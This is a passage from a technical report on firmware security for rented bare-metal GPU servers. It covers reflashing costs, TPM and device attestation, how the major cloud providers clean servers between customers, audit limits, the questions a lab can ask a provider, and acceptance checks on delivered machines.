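| 16 at a time, rented out as one block | 12 hours | 24,576 | 1.6% |

The limit on batch size matters far more than the reflash itself. Raising it from 16 to 64 would cut the loss for one block from 24,576 to 6,144 GPU-hours. But the provider has a good reason to start slowly, because a faulty firmware image could disable every server that receives it. A sensible compromise is to reflash a few servers, confirm that they start, and then do the rest in large batches.

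At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the worst case in the table costs about $74,000. That is less than 2% of what the lab would pay for a month and about 0.05% of a three-year lease. The provider loses this money only if another customer is waiting for the servers. The objection is much stronger for short rentals, where 45 minutes of reflashing after an eight-hour job adds about 9% to the time the server is occupied.

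The risk of breaking hardware is harder to dismiss, because an interrupted or faulty write can leave a component unable to start. OpenStack tells operators to check for permanent damage after a failed cleaning. Ironic blocks changes to a server's power state during cleaning and leaves the server on if cleaning fails, since turning it off could make things worse.

If 1 reflash in 1,000 disables a server, a provider that reflashes 256 servers at each turnover has about a 23% chance of disabling at least one. If a repair takes two weeks, each disabled server loses another 2,688 GPU-hours, which averages about 690 per turnover. With monthly turnovers, reflashing would disable about three servers a year on average.

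A server with a protected golden image can usually restore itself after a bad write, while one without it may need a technician or a new board. The hardware that makes a reflash trustworthy therefore also makes frequent reflashing cheaper.

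## Attestation: proving what firmware a server started with

A provider can clean a server by reflashing its firmware, but the next tenant has only the provider's word that the server is clean. Attestation can give the tenant separate evidence. Its value depends mainly on how much of the firmware the signed report covers and whether the tenant knows which hashes to expect.

### How a TPM report works

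A TPM keeps measurements in numbered registers. Software can't set one of the start-up registers to a value of its choice. It can only extend the register, and TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II* gives the formula:

new register value = hash(old register value joined to the component's digest)

At each stage of start-up, the code already running hashes the next component, extends a register with that hash (the digest), adds an entry to an event log, and then runs the component. An altered component can't keep its own digest out of the register, because the previous component records it first. Nothing can undo that change to the register until the server restarts.

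The measurements can be trusted only if the first code to run can be trusted. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023), the industry standard for these measurements, requires start-up to begin in code that only the manufacturer can change. If an attacker alters that code anyway, it can record the digests of genuine firmware, whatever actually loads after it.

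A tenant or provider checks the result from another machine, called the verifier:

1. The verifier sends a fresh random number, or nonce.
2. The TPM signs the register values together with the nonce.
3. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce. An old report would contain the wrong nonce.
4. The verifier replays the log, repeating the hash calculation from its entries, and checks that the result matches the signed registers.
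5. The verifier compares the entries with reference values.

The server keeps the log in ordinary memory, where malware can edit it. Step 4 exposes any change to the digests but not to the labels beside them, because the hash doesn't include an entry's type or description (Unmitigated Risk, *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server*). A verifier should therefore rely on the digest, not on a label such as "boot loader".

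### Example: one altered option ROM

Suppose UEFI records the option ROMs of three cards in one register, and the second card carries an implant. Real digests are too long to work through by hand, so this example replaces the hash with arithmetic. The old value and the digest are written side by side as one number, and the register's new value is the remainder after dividing that number by 97. With genuine firmware, the register holds 41 after the first card. The second card's digest is 17, which makes the combined number 4117 and the new value 43.

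| Card | Genuine digest | Register | Digest with implant | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 00 | – | 00 |
| First | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Second | 17 | 43 | **63** | **89** |
| Third | 58 | 90 | 58 | **34** |

The third card is clean, but the final value is still wrong because each value depends on the ones before it. The log's second entry shows where the problem is, since it is 63 and the reference value is 17. If the implant changes that entry to 17, replaying the log gives 90, which doesn't match the 34 that the TPM signed.

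The result also depends on the order of the digests. Recording the same three genuine ones in the order 41, 58, 17 would give 75 instead of 90. In this toy version, an attacker could soon find an extra entry that brings the register back to 90, but with a real hash function this is impractical.

### Which firmware the host's TPM covers

The standard assigns each register to a type of code or configuration. According to TianoCore, most even-numbered registers are for code and most odd-numbered ones are for configuration.

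| Register | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 0 | The manufacturer's UEFI code and built-in drivers |
| 1 | UEFI settings and boot order |
| 2 | Option ROMs and drivers from add-in cards |
| 3 | Configuration of those cards and drivers |
| 4 | Boot loader and attempts to boot |
| 5 | Boot loader configuration and the disk's partition table |
| 6 | Whatever the manufacturer chooses |
| 7 | Secure-boot settings and keys |
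| 8–15 | Operating system |

An attestation report can leave out some registers. Version 4.0 of NVIDIA's attestation guide for switch trays supported only registers 0 and 7, so a report with just those two would miss an altered option ROM, which is measured into register 2.

Even a full set of registers usually doesn't cover the BMC's own firmware. The BMC is already running when UEFI starts, so UEFI can't measure its firmware before it runs. The Trusted Computing Group's standard requires UEFI to try to detect processors other than the host's and record details such as their type and version. It is less strict about hashing their firmware. UEFI should measure firmware that only it can update, but doesn't have to. If something else can update the firmware, the standard lists the measurement as mandatory but qualifies this with the words "If measured".

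A BMC may instead have its own TPM and chain of measurements, according to TianoCore's *Looking Forward*. A tenant then needs a separate report from that TPM.

Drives, network cards and GPUs have a similar gap. UEFI records the option ROM that a card gives the host to run, but not the firmware that the card runs itself. The standard recommends that UEFI collect hashes from devices that can report them and add these to the host's TPM. If manufacturers did this, a tenant could check many devices through the TPM, the one chip it can usually reach. The recommendation may become mandatory in a later version, but the Trusted Computing Group's website still listed the 2023 version as the latest in September 2026.

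### Devices that sign their own reports

Some components can attest to their own firmware through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard for secure messages between devices. The device, or a root-of-trust chip beside it, holds a private key, and a certificate from the manufacturer shows that the key belongs to genuine hardware. When a verifier sends a nonce, the device signs it together with hashes of its firmware.

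A separate root of trust can attest to the BMC's firmware. In the switch trays of its GB200 racks, NVIDIA gives the BMC, UEFI, programmable logic and switch chips separate roots of trust. Each root of trust signs a report on two stored copies of its component's firmware, so a verifier can also detect an implant in the spare copy. The BMC collects the reports and passes them on. A compromised BMC could withhold a report, but it couldn't forge one without the private key of the root of trust that signs it.

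Tenants may have trouble getting these reports. On the switch tray, the verifier has to log in to the BMC or the switch's operating system. On a BlueField card, NVIDIA's procedure requires a login to the card's BMC. A provider that correctly denies tenants these logins also prevents them from getting the reports directly. The provider can solve this by accepting a nonce from the tenant, passing it to the device and returning the signed report, which the provider can't change without invalidating the signature.

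The BlueField procedure has two targets, one for the network and Arm processor firmware and one for the card's BMC, so a tenant needs both reports. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists what the first report contains on BlueField-3. NVIDIA publishes reference values for the hashes of the security controller, network and Arm firmware, but not for the card's rollback counters or security settings, which vary between cards.

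The list also has no entry for the full operating system installed on the card. An earlier tenant could have left an implant there through the card's default mode, and the three firmware hashes could still match. Ruling out such an implant requires a measured boot of that operating system or a fresh installation.

Support for attestation on network cards depends on the firmware version as well as the model. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists support on ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8, ConnectX-9 and BlueField-3. But an early release of ConnectX-7 firmware could present the card's certificate but not prove that the card held the matching private key. NVIDIA described both that check and the measurement function as "not functional yet". NVIDIA now publishes hashes for four stages of ConnectX-7 firmware alongside the firmware downloads.

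GPUs are easier for a tenant to check because the request goes through the driver on the host. A developer's question on NVIDIA's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, outlines the process on Hopper GPUs. The driver passes a nonce to the GPU, which returns signed measurements. The verifier checks the GPU's certificate and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values for the VBIOS and the driver. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists separate results for whether the measurements match and whether the nonce matches, and a verifier should require both.

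NVIDIA runs an online service that verifies GPU attestation, and offers software for customers who want to build their own verifier. It presents GPU attestation mainly as the step before confidential computing, so a tenant that doesn't plan to use confidential computing should confirm that attestation works without it.

### Caliptra and the state of deployment

Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that chip makers build into processors, GPUs and drives. Microsoft founded the project with AMD, Google and NVIDIA in 2022. The specification, hardware design and firmware are public, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025). Outsiders can therefore inspect the code that takes the first measurements, whereas today each manufacturer typically has its own closed version.

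Caliptra is in the middle of its rollout. Microsoft reported "broad adoption" in October 2025, and according to the CHIPS Alliance, the project's specification includes commitments to use Caliptra in Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and in AMD's server processors. CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced the release of version 2.1 of the hardware design on October 15, but a published design takes time to reach a chip and then a server. A tenant can't tell from these announcements whether a particular rented machine has Caliptra, or whether anyone can get an attestation report from it.

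| Mechanism | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Host TPM reports | Available on nearly all servers |
| GPU attestation | Available, with new NVIDIA software released this year |
| Attestation by ConnectX-7 and later cards, and BlueField-3 | Available with suitable firmware |
| BMC firmware attested by a separate chip | Available on some systems, including GB200 switch trays |
| Caliptra | Entering new chips |
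| UEFI adding device reports to the host's TPM | Recommended in the standard, not required |
| Authenticated link between processor and TPM | Draft guidance |

The software in the second row is NVIDIA's attestation toolkit. Its first final version came out in January 2026, and version 1.2.0 was out by March. "Available" means a provider could use the mechanism, though many may not.

### Bolted: attestation under the tenant's control

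Bolted, a 2019 research system, showed that a bare-metal tenant could run the checks itself. Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues split the cloud into separate services so that the provider had to run only the one that assigns servers and connects them to networks. That service had about 3,000 lines of code, few enough for a tenant to inspect.

A new server first goes into an "airlock", a network isolated from the tenant's other machines and from other servers awaiting checks. There it loads LinuxBoot, a small open-source replacement for much of UEFI, and an agent for Keylime, the attestation software. The agent sends the TPM's report to a verifier that the tenant controls. If the report passes, the server receives the tenant's operating system and the keys to its encrypted disk and network. If it fails, the server goes to a pool of rejected machines.

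A server that fails attestation never gets the keys. Bolted also keeps the tenant's disk on the network rather than in the server, so the tenant doesn't have to trust the provider to erase local drives.

Attestation added about 25% to the time needed to prepare a server. With LinuxBoot in the server's flash, preparation took under three minutes without attestation and under four with it. LinuxBoot saved more time than attestation added, since it completed the server's initial start-up in 40 seconds, compared with about four minutes for UEFI.

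These times come from one server with a real TPM. The other tests used 16 older servers without TPMs, so the researchers simulated the chip and its delays. Performance held steady with up to eight servers starting at once but fell with 16, partly because the prototype checked only one server at a time. Checking 256 servers one at a time, at a minute each, would take more than four hours, so a large cluster needs parallel checks.

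Protecting against an untrusted provider network added much more overhead. Encrypting traffic between servers slowed one scientific program by about 18% and another, which communicates heavily, by about 200%. A large sorting job ran about 30% slower with both disk and network encryption. AI training also involves heavy communication, but these tests used a 10-gigabit network and old processors, so the percentages don't transfer to a modern GPU cluster.

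Tenants still had to trust the provider's published list of which TPM belonged to which server. Bolted's guarantee that memory would be wiped after a tenant left also depended on the provider being unable to reflash the firmware remotely through the BMC. The attestation check didn't cover firmware in the BMC, GPUs or network cards. Encryption limited what a malicious network card or drive controller could read, but a malicious device might still attack the host directly.

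In 2019, the researchers noted that there was no standard, working way to attest the firmware of such devices to an outside party. SPDM now provides one, which makes a more complete version of Bolted possible. Keylime has also lasted, and Unmitigated Risk calls it the most mature open-source attestation framework. A tenant with direct access to the TPM, as at Lambda, could run Keylime without waiting for the provider to adopt the rest of Bolted, but would still need reference values for the manufacturer's firmware.

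### The missing reference values

No public database of correct TPM values exists, according to Unmitigated Risk, whose author has worked on firmware transparency at Google. One reason is the number of valid combinations. A fleet with 3 firmware versions, 2 boot loaders, 4 kernels and 3 start-up disk images has 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 72 valid combinations on one hardware model, and 360 across five models. The order of measurements can also vary from one start of the same machine to the next, which changes the final value.

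Checking individual log entries avoids most of this problem. The same fleet needs only 12 reference values per hardware model, one for each component version, instead of 72. Intel's, Google's and Microsoft's attestation services check properties of the log for this reason. But some manufacturers record measurements in undocumented formats, and a log entry for a piece of firmware may contain little more than its memory address and size.

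Standard formats for publishing reference values exist, and NVIDIA uses one for its network cards. Most server manufacturers don't publish values for their firmware, so organisations usually record their own from machines they believe are clean.

Taking reference values from a newly delivered server is risky for a tenant, because the server may already have an implant, which would then be recorded as clean. Comparing all 256 servers in an order is safer, because a single altered machine would differ from the rest. The comparison fails if every server has the same implant, or if the provider changed the firmware before delivery.

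A lab can do better by getting values from the manufacturer or by measuring a separately bought server of the same model. If neither is possible, the lab has to rely on a signed list from the provider.

### Failed checks that nobody acts on

NVIDIA describes measured boot as an audit trail. An audit trail helps only if someone reads it and responds. NICo's optional attestation, for instance, has a permissive mode that leaves the response to site policy.

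Some attestation failures are false alarms. NVIDIA repairs some Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off faulty memory channels, which changes the measurements that the GPU reports. Drivers older than r550.127.05 treat the changed measurements as a mismatch, and NVIDIA states that the resulting failures are not a security vulnerability. An operator who sees several of these failures may start approving every GPU that fails. It is better to update the driver and repeat the check, because a GPU that was only repaired should then pass, while one with altered firmware should still fail.

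A tenant can make a failed attestation harder to ignore by withholding something valuable from the server, as Bolted does with its encryption keys. For an AI lab, that could be the key to the model weights. An engineer in a hurry would then have to override the policy deliberately, which would leave a record.

### Genuine reports from the wrong chip

A nonce proves that a report is new, but not which server it describes. An altered server could forward the nonce to a clean one and return the clean server's validly signed report. The verifier therefore has to know which TPM belongs to the server it is checking. Bolted gets this information from the provider, so a dishonest provider could still deceive the tenant.

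Valid reports from a BMC, a DPU and eight GPUs show that ten genuine devices exist somewhere, but not that they are in the same server. A tenant who relies on the provider to collect the reports needs a record, ideally from the manufacturer, of which device certificates belong to each server.

An attacker can also tamper with the signals on the wires between the server's processor and its TPM. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026) describes an attacker who blocks the real measurements and substitutes genuine-looking ones. In another version, the attacker diverts the true measurements to a second TPM, feeds false ones to the real TPM, and then switches it back in. The attacker has to keep the true measurements out of the real TPM, because adding false ones to them would leave the register with an unexpected value.

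These attacks normally require physical access. But on some servers, a programmable logic chip already sits between the processor and the TPM, and according to the guidance, someone who gains remote control of that chip might not need physical access. The chip keeps its configuration between tenants, so a tenant who altered it might be able to falsify the next tenant's report.

The guidance proposes an authenticated connection between the processor and the TPM. A root of trust inside the processor would record the early firmware and the TPM's identity, so that a verifier could check that the processor and TPM belong together. The guidance was still a draft for public comment in May 2026, and it says not to design products from it yet.

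### Changes after the check, and old signed firmware

A boot report describes the server at startup. The Trusted Computing Group warns that some device firmware can change while the operating system is running, leaving registers 2 and 3 out of date until the next restart. A server that passed its check on delivery could therefore be running different card firmware a month later.

Continuous attestation covers part of this period. In Bolted, Linux records a hash of each program and important file as it loads, and Keylime compares these hashes with a list from the tenant. In a test, Keylime detected an unapproved script in under a second, and the other servers cut off the affected machine after about three seconds. This helps against someone who breaks into the host, but it doesn't detect new firmware in a BMC or network card. To check those, the tenant or provider has to request fresh SPDM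 reports during the rental.

Firmware that matches its reference value can still be dangerous. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3033, August 2026* (2026) describes a flaw that could let an attacker run code on the security processor inside AMD's server chips. AMD fixed it in 2024, but an attacker with physical access could bring the flaw back by installing older firmware. Supermicro has prepared further updates for three generations of its boards.

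Attestation can guard against unsafe firmware versions better than secure boot alone, because the verifier can reject a version that the server itself would accept. But someone must remove a version's reference values from the verifier's list when that version becomes unsafe. Otherwise, the verifier will eventually approve firmware with well-known flaws.

A flaw in the measuring code is harder to deal with. Binarly found that the root of trust on the Supermicro board verified only the first stage of the BMC's start-up code, so checking that stage's hash would not have revealed the altered kernel. A verifier needs to know which code each measurement covers as well as whether the measurement matches.

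### What confidential computing takes off the list

With attestation alone, a tenant must check every component that could steal data. Confidential computing reduces the number of components to check by encrypting data so that fewer of them can read it. On the CPU, it protects computation inside the chip and encrypts data in main memory, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025). NVIDIA extended this protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation, followed by Blackwell.

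The protected area is normally a virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* describe attaching GPUs to a confidential virtual machine on a host with Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP and encrypting transfers between the GPUs and the virtual machine. A bare-metal tenant has to run this virtual machine itself, which adds back the software layer that bare metal removed, but under the tenant's control.

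| Part | If an attacker controls it during confidential computing |
|---|---|
| Processor and its security firmware | Can read or alter protected data |
| GPU and its firmware | Can read or alter the data it processes |
| BMC | Should see only encrypted memory, but can shut the server down |
| Host operating system and hypervisor | Should not be able to read protected data, but can refuse to run it |
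| DPU, network cards and drives | Can read only what the tenant sends them unencrypted |

A previous tenant's implant in the BMC or the DPU, the most likely hiding places, is therefore much less useful for stealing model weights. It could still disrupt the server and read any data that the lab handles outside the protected area. Traffic between servers needs its own encryption, which causes a slowdown like the one Bolted measured.

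A lab still needs attestation to know that the protection is on before it sends anything secret. Intel describes a combined check in which its service verifies the processor's side and NVIDIA's service verifies the GPU. The tenant then depends less on the provider and more on the two chip manufacturers, including for the reference values.

Independent experts can't fully examine what those manufacturers have built. According to Gu (2026), the lack of public specifications makes it harder to judge whether NVIDIA's GPU protection meets a given security need.

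Published attacks have also broken some of the technology that attestation relies on. Unmitigated Risk cites the March 2026 extraction of a master key for SGX, an older Intel technology, from Gemini Lake chips. Gemini Lake is a low-power consumer line, so this attack doesn't directly expose servers with TDX. Unmitigated Risk also cites Google's discovery that AMD used an insecure hash when checking signatures on microcode, the updatable code that controls how the processor works (CVE-2024-56161). This flaw is more relevant to rented servers, because tenants rely on the same kind of check to keep altered code out of the processor.

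The AMD rollback flaw requires physical access, so AMD treats it as outside SEV-SNP's threat model. A former tenant who only had remote access to the server couldn't use it, but the provider's staff have physical access.

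## What providers disclose, and what to ask before renting

Oracle, AWS and Google have published fairly detailed accounts of how they protect firmware on bare-metal servers, but give tenants few ways to verify those accounts. Lambda gives tenants direct access to the TPM, but its announcement doesn't mention reflashing. A lab will therefore have to ask almost any provider for something the provider hasn't published.

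### How Oracle, AWS and Google protect firmware

Oracle erases firmware and reinstalls it. According to Oracle's *Secure Compute*, this happens every time a server goes to a new tenant, whatever the type of instance. The fullest account is by Carne, in *First principles baking security into the cloud*:

1. Oracle cycles the power, and a root-of-trust card starts before most other components.
2. The card checks a BMC image from Oracle's control systems, erases the BMC's storage using electrical signals on its pins, and writes the new image.
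3. The fresh BMC rewrites the UEFI flash.
4. The host starts with the new UEFI, and Oracle reinstalls the firmware on the network cards, drives and GPUs.

Oracle replaces the old BMC and UEFI firmware without relying on it, so that firmware can't fake the replacement. The last step may be weaker, because the card can force only some components into a mode that runs just their permanent start-up code. For the others, Oracle uses the manufacturer's tools, which may rely on the suspect firmware. Carne doesn't specify which components get which treatment. If a wipe fails, Oracle keeps the server from customers until its security team has investigated.

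Oracle decided against simply locking firmware because customers wanted to change it. After cleaning, the card locks some of the hardware, but Carne doesn't list what stays writable. This matters on a long lease because an intruder in the lab's own system might alter firmware that Oracle won't rewrite until the lease ends.

AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes a security chip on the motherboard that, in bare-metal mode, stops the host's processors from updating firmware. When the server starts, the chip holds the processors and the BMC in reset while a separate card, the Nitro Controller, verifies the BIOS, the BMC and all other system firmware. According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, the controller manages a bare-metal server through a private connection to the BMC. AWS doesn't mention a routine reflash between customers.

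Google puts its own chip, Titan, between a processor and the flash that holds its start-up firmware. As Google's *Titan hardware chip* (2025) explains, Titan checks the firmware's signature before the processor can start, and checks any update before it reaches the flash. Google's list of threats (2024) includes an attacker who rents bare-metal servers to find a component that would let them persist and attack later tenants. Between bare-metal customers, Google power-cycles the whole server and confirms that its firmware measurements match the expected ones. It can also revoke old firmware that still has a valid signature.

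All three designs should have stopped the Cloudborne change. AWS's chip would have blocked the write, and Titan would have rejected the altered image because its signature no longer matched. Oracle might have allowed the write, but would have erased the change at turnover. Oracle might not have learned of the attack, though, because its published sequence doesn't include reading the old firmware before erasing it.

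These are the companies' own descriptions. Carne writes that Cloudborne did not affect Oracle, but Eclypsium tested only IBM.

### Custom boards and bought servers

The largest clouds can build these protections because they design much of their own hardware. Oracle, for example, designs its motherboards and develops their BIOS and BMC firmware. A smaller provider usually buys finished servers and can't put its own chip between the BMC and its flash, so it depends on the manufacturer's root of trust, update process and patches. It may have to manage several manufacturers' versions of each.

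A smaller provider can still add management software and DPUs. Supermicro's *SuperCloud Director* describes a package for neoclouds that combines BlueField DPUs with NICo (under its full name, NCX Infra Controller). Supermicro advertises "firmware validation and updates" and "secure node wiping". Neither phrase necessarily means a reflash, and NICo doesn't reflash firmware by default.

Custom hardware doesn't remove the dependence on manufacturers, since the largest clouds also buy GPUs from NVIDIA. Google now rents bare-metal servers with NVIDIA's GB300 and Vera Rubin chips, and each Vera Rubin server has eight ConnectX-9 network cards. Google last updated its description of the power cycle in September 2024, before it offered either kind of server. A lab should ask whether the check covers the firmware of the GPUs, their boards and the network cards.

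### What the published documents cover

In the table, "not stated" means that the provider's documents cited here don't address the point. The provider may still do the work.

| Provider | Firmware between customers | Components named | Provider's own check | What a bare-metal tenant can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Erases and reinstalls | BMC, UEFI, network cards, drives, GPUs | Confirms that the process finished | Host TPM on listed models, none with GPUs |
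| AWS | Blocks changes; reflash not stated | BIOS, BMC, "all other system firmware" | Verifies firmware before start-up | No access to AWS's virtual TPM |
| Google | Blocks unauthorised updates; routine reflash not stated | "Full system", with no itemised list | Attested power cycle | Virtual TPM on some models, including both with GPUs |
| IBM | Reflashes the BMC, according to its 2019 notice | BMC | Not stated for bare metal | TPM on its newer VPC servers |
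| Lambda | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Host TPM |
| DigitalOcean | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The omission of CoreWeave, Crusoe and Nebius from the table is not evidence about their practices. Crusoe and Nebius mainly rent virtual machines, so a lab should also ask them how they prevent a virtual machine from changing the firmware of its assigned GPUs.

Oracle's *Shielded Instances* lists the bare-metal models on which a customer can turn on the TPM and secure boot. On Linux, Oracle offers its own measured-boot service only for virtual machines and suggests open-source software for bare metal. Oracle also doesn't generate or save known-good measurements, so a tenant who obtains a TPM report still needs to get them elsewhere.

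AWS's virtual TPM works only on virtual machines, including P5 and P6 GPU instances, according to AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances*. Customers who rent bare-metal servers from AWS therefore can't use it.

Google's *Bare metal instances* lists only two bare-metal types that support virtual TPM features, the GB300 servers and a general-purpose model. Google's list of machine types adds the Vera Rubin servers to those two. A virtual TPM is part of the provider's system, so it can't give a tenant evidence independent of that provider.

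IBM's position is harder to establish because its documents cover different products. *Securing the Boot Process for IBM Cloud Bare Metal Servers for VPC* (Wing, 2023) announced secure boot and TPM 2.0 for IBM's newer bare-metal line. *How well do you know your hypervisor and firmware* describes a security module that checks a server's firmware before the main processor starts and replaces it if the signature is wrong. IBM describes this module for virtual servers, though it would be valuable on a rented physical machine. The index of *Bare Metal Servers for Classic*, IBM's older line, includes a topic called "Attestation", so a customer should ask what that covers. The 2019 notice, IBM's clearest promise about reflashing, applies only to the BMC.

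Lambda tells customers they can use the TPM for "full-stack attestation". That TPM usually doesn't cover the BMC or DPU, so a lab should ask whether Lambda also passes on signed reports from those components. DigitalOcean's support page for bare-metal GPUs doesn't discuss turnover between tenants.

Some providers describe a step that sounds like reflashing the firmware but may not be. The telecoms company Lumen resets the server's hardware controller to factory settings before reuse, according to its *Deleting a bare metal server*. A factory reset normally restores settings and deletes accounts without rewriting the firmware. IBM's old process also failed to rewrite it.

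### What a SOC 2 report can show

Providers often answer security questions with an audit report. The most common is SOC 2, for which an independent accountant examines a company's controls in areas such as security and confidentiality. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. NVIDIA's requirements for AI clouds accept Type 1, so a provider can meet them before any auditor has tested how well its turnover process works.

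SOC 2 does not require a test of firmware. The provider describes its own controls, and the auditor examines them against general criteria. If the stated control is "we sanitise servers between customers", the auditor may check only that the provider erased the drives. Eclypsium argues that SOC 2 and ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, need adapted controls to cover hardware and firmware. Eclypsium sells such controls, but its argument follows from how these audits work.

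A report that names a reflashing control is better evidence, but auditors usually test only a sample. Suppose the provider skips the reflash in 1 of every 20 turnovers and the auditor examines 25 at random. The chance that the auditor sees no failure is:

0.95^25 ≈ 0.28, or 28%

The auditor will also normally examine job records, not flash chips. If malicious firmware faked an update, the record would show a success.

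A lab should ask for the full Type 2 report rather than a certificate or a public summary. Providers usually share the full report under a confidentiality agreement. The lab should check that it covers the bare-metal service and the right data centre, then read the exact wording of the turnover control, the auditor's test and any exceptions.

### Questions for a provider

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | An answer that isn't enough |
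|---|---|---|
| When did you last rewrite this machine's firmware? | A record for its serial number with the components, image hashes, method, date and result | "We wipe every server" |
| Which components did you cover? | A list for the exact server model, including anything left out | "All firmware" |
| What should each component report? | Signed reference values, preferably from the manufacturer | Version numbers |
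| Can a tenant reach the BMC or DPU? | The lock settings for each server, and permission to test them from the host | "The management network is private" |
| Who has used the machine before? | Its installation date, number of earlier tenancies and repair history | "It's dedicated to you" |
| Will you warn us before changing firmware? | A notice period in the contract, with new reference values before each change | A general maintenance page |

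The first record is much stronger if it includes a hash of the flash contents, read back after the write by something other than the suspect component. For BlueField cards, NVIDIA lets an operator retrieve the hash and version of the golden images stored for recovery. A provider could share these, but they identify the firmware the card would restore, which may differ from the firmware it is running.

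A lab can estimate its exposure from the number and dates of a server's earlier tenancies, so the provider doesn't need to name the customers. The most useful answer is that there were no earlier tenancies, if delivery records support it.

Labs can easily forget to ask whether a provider gives notice of firmware changes. Authorised updates and attacks both change a server's measurements, so a lab that gets no warning has to investigate every update or start ignoring mismatches.

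Some providers will object that a detailed firmware inventory would help attackers. That is a good reason not to publish one, but they can share it under a confidentiality agreement. A provider that has never kept records for each machine can't produce them for past changes of tenant, but it can reflash the firmware on the lab's servers before delivery while one of the lab's engineers watches and keeps a copy of the results.

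A practical test can supplement the paperwork. After Cloudborne, The Register (2019) advised customers to rent a test server and check it for firmware vulnerabilities and persistence. Eclypsium found it hard to get the same machine back, but a cooperative provider can reserve it. The provider's staff could put a harmless, marked firmware image on one server and send the server through the normal turnover process without telling the people who run that process. The lab and the provider would then check whether the mark was still there. The result would apply only to that component and server model, so the BMC and the DPU are the most useful components to test.

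### New machines, dedicated pools and long leases

A contract can reduce the number of earlier tenants a lab has to worry about, but the provider still has to clean or prove something under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Exposure to earlier tenants | What to put in the contract |
|---|---|---|
| New hardware | None at delivery | Firmware checks on arrival, and new machines as spares |
| Dedicated pool | From before the pool began, and through used spares | A full reflash at the start and for every replacement |
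| Long lease from shared stock | From before the lease, and through replacements | The same, plus a right to keep the same physical machines |
| Ordinary shared stock | At every new assignment | A reflash record with every delivery |

New hardware gives the strongest protection from earlier tenants, but none from tampering in the supply chain. Oracle sets a good example by putting newly delivered servers through the same wipe as returned ones. A lab that wants an older, cheaper GPU may have trouble getting a new machine.

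A "dedicated" server may have had earlier tenants. Lambda describes its Superclusters as physically isolated and single-tenant, which rules out other customers during the rental but not before it, so the lab still has to ask whether the machines are new.

A long lease doesn't guarantee an unused machine. IBM lets customers convert eligible monthly servers to one-year or three-year contracts, but the conversion doesn't change the firmware already on the server.

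A long rental also doesn't always mean keeping the same machine. If a customer leaves a bare-metal server stopped for more than 48 hours, Oracle takes the hardware back and restarts the customer's system on another machine, according to Oracle's *Hardware Reclamation for Stopped Bare Metal Instances*. The new machine may have a different BIOS version, settings and processor microcode. A lab that stops its servers over a long weekend could return to hardware that doesn't match its reference values. Oracle's published process should clean the replacements first, but the lab would have to repeat its checks on them.

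For servers that will hold valuable model weights, the best choice is usually new hardware or a dedicated pool with equally clean spares. Shared stock can be reasonable if the provider reflashes the important components from outside and supplies a record for each machine. It may then be safer than a dedicated pool of used servers that nobody has reflashed.

The lab should put the provider's answers in the contract, because a sales presentation or web page can change without notice. As a partial precedent, AWS (2026) tells customers that its service terms include its restrictions on staff access to their systems. A firmware clause could require a reflash before delivery, a record for each server and advance notice of changes. It should also require the provider to tell the lab if it later finds altered firmware on a machine the lab has used, since the lab may need to replace keys or assume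 someone has copied its weights.

Nathan Thomas, a senior vice-president at Oracle, says in Computer Weekly's *Oracle Cloud Infrastructure* that Oracle's largest customers rent bare metal and run their own AI software on it. A lab of that size has the bargaining power to make reflash records a condition of the deal, but a small customer may have to accept standard terms.

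## Checking a delivered server, acting on the result and handing it back

A lab should check a newly delivered server before putting any model weights, passwords or access keys on it. Most of the checks need only administrator rights on the host, but a compromised component can falsify many of the results. Chips that sign reports about the server's firmware provide better evidence, provided the lab verifies the reports on another machine.

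These checks show the machine's present state, not its history. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*, a NIST guide by Boyens, Brown and colleagues, treats a device's integrity and its provenance as separate questions. In a passage quoted in Eclypsium's *The Root of Supply Chain Security*, the guide describes provenance as the full history of a device, including changes to its components. A server can pass every check after dozens of tenants, or after a reflash last week removed an implant. It can also pass with an implant still in place if the checks don't cover the affected component.

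### Six checks before any secrets

The lab should start the server from its own operating-system image, on a network cut off from its other machines. The US National Security Agency's *Procurement and Acceptance Testing Guide for Servers, Laptops, and Desktop Computers* (2023) suggests testing on an isolated network because a compromised machine could attack whatever it connects to. The lab needs its own image because a provider's image may give the provider access to the server. On one cluster that Nanos and colleagues tested, a single key belonging to the provider gave administrator access to every node without a password.

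The table lists the checks in the order the lab should do them.

| Check | Access needed | What a pass shows | How a compromised component could mislead it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record component identities | Host administrator, plus the manufacturer's parts list | The parts match the list | A part can report a false identity, and altered firmware can keep the true one |
| Compare firmware versions with security advisories | Host administrator, plus the BMC's version from the provider | No component reports a version with known flaws | Firmware can report a false version or change without a new one |
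| Test whether the host can reach the BMC or DPU | Host administrator, plus the provider's permission | The tested routes are closed now | An implant can close a route after using it |
| Inspect secure-boot keys and boot entries | Host administrator | The settings look normal | Altered UEFI can return false settings |
| Verify TPM and device attestation | The TPM, a separate verifier, and the provider's help with the BMC and DPU | The measured firmware matches its reference values | Altered early start-up code can record false hashes, and a report can come from another machine |
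| Look for outliers across the delivery | Results from every server | No server differs from the rest | Every server can have the same implant |

The lab gets parts lists, version numbers, access test results and secure-boot settings through the server it is testing, so a failed check is informative, but a pass mainly rules out carelessness and crude attacks.

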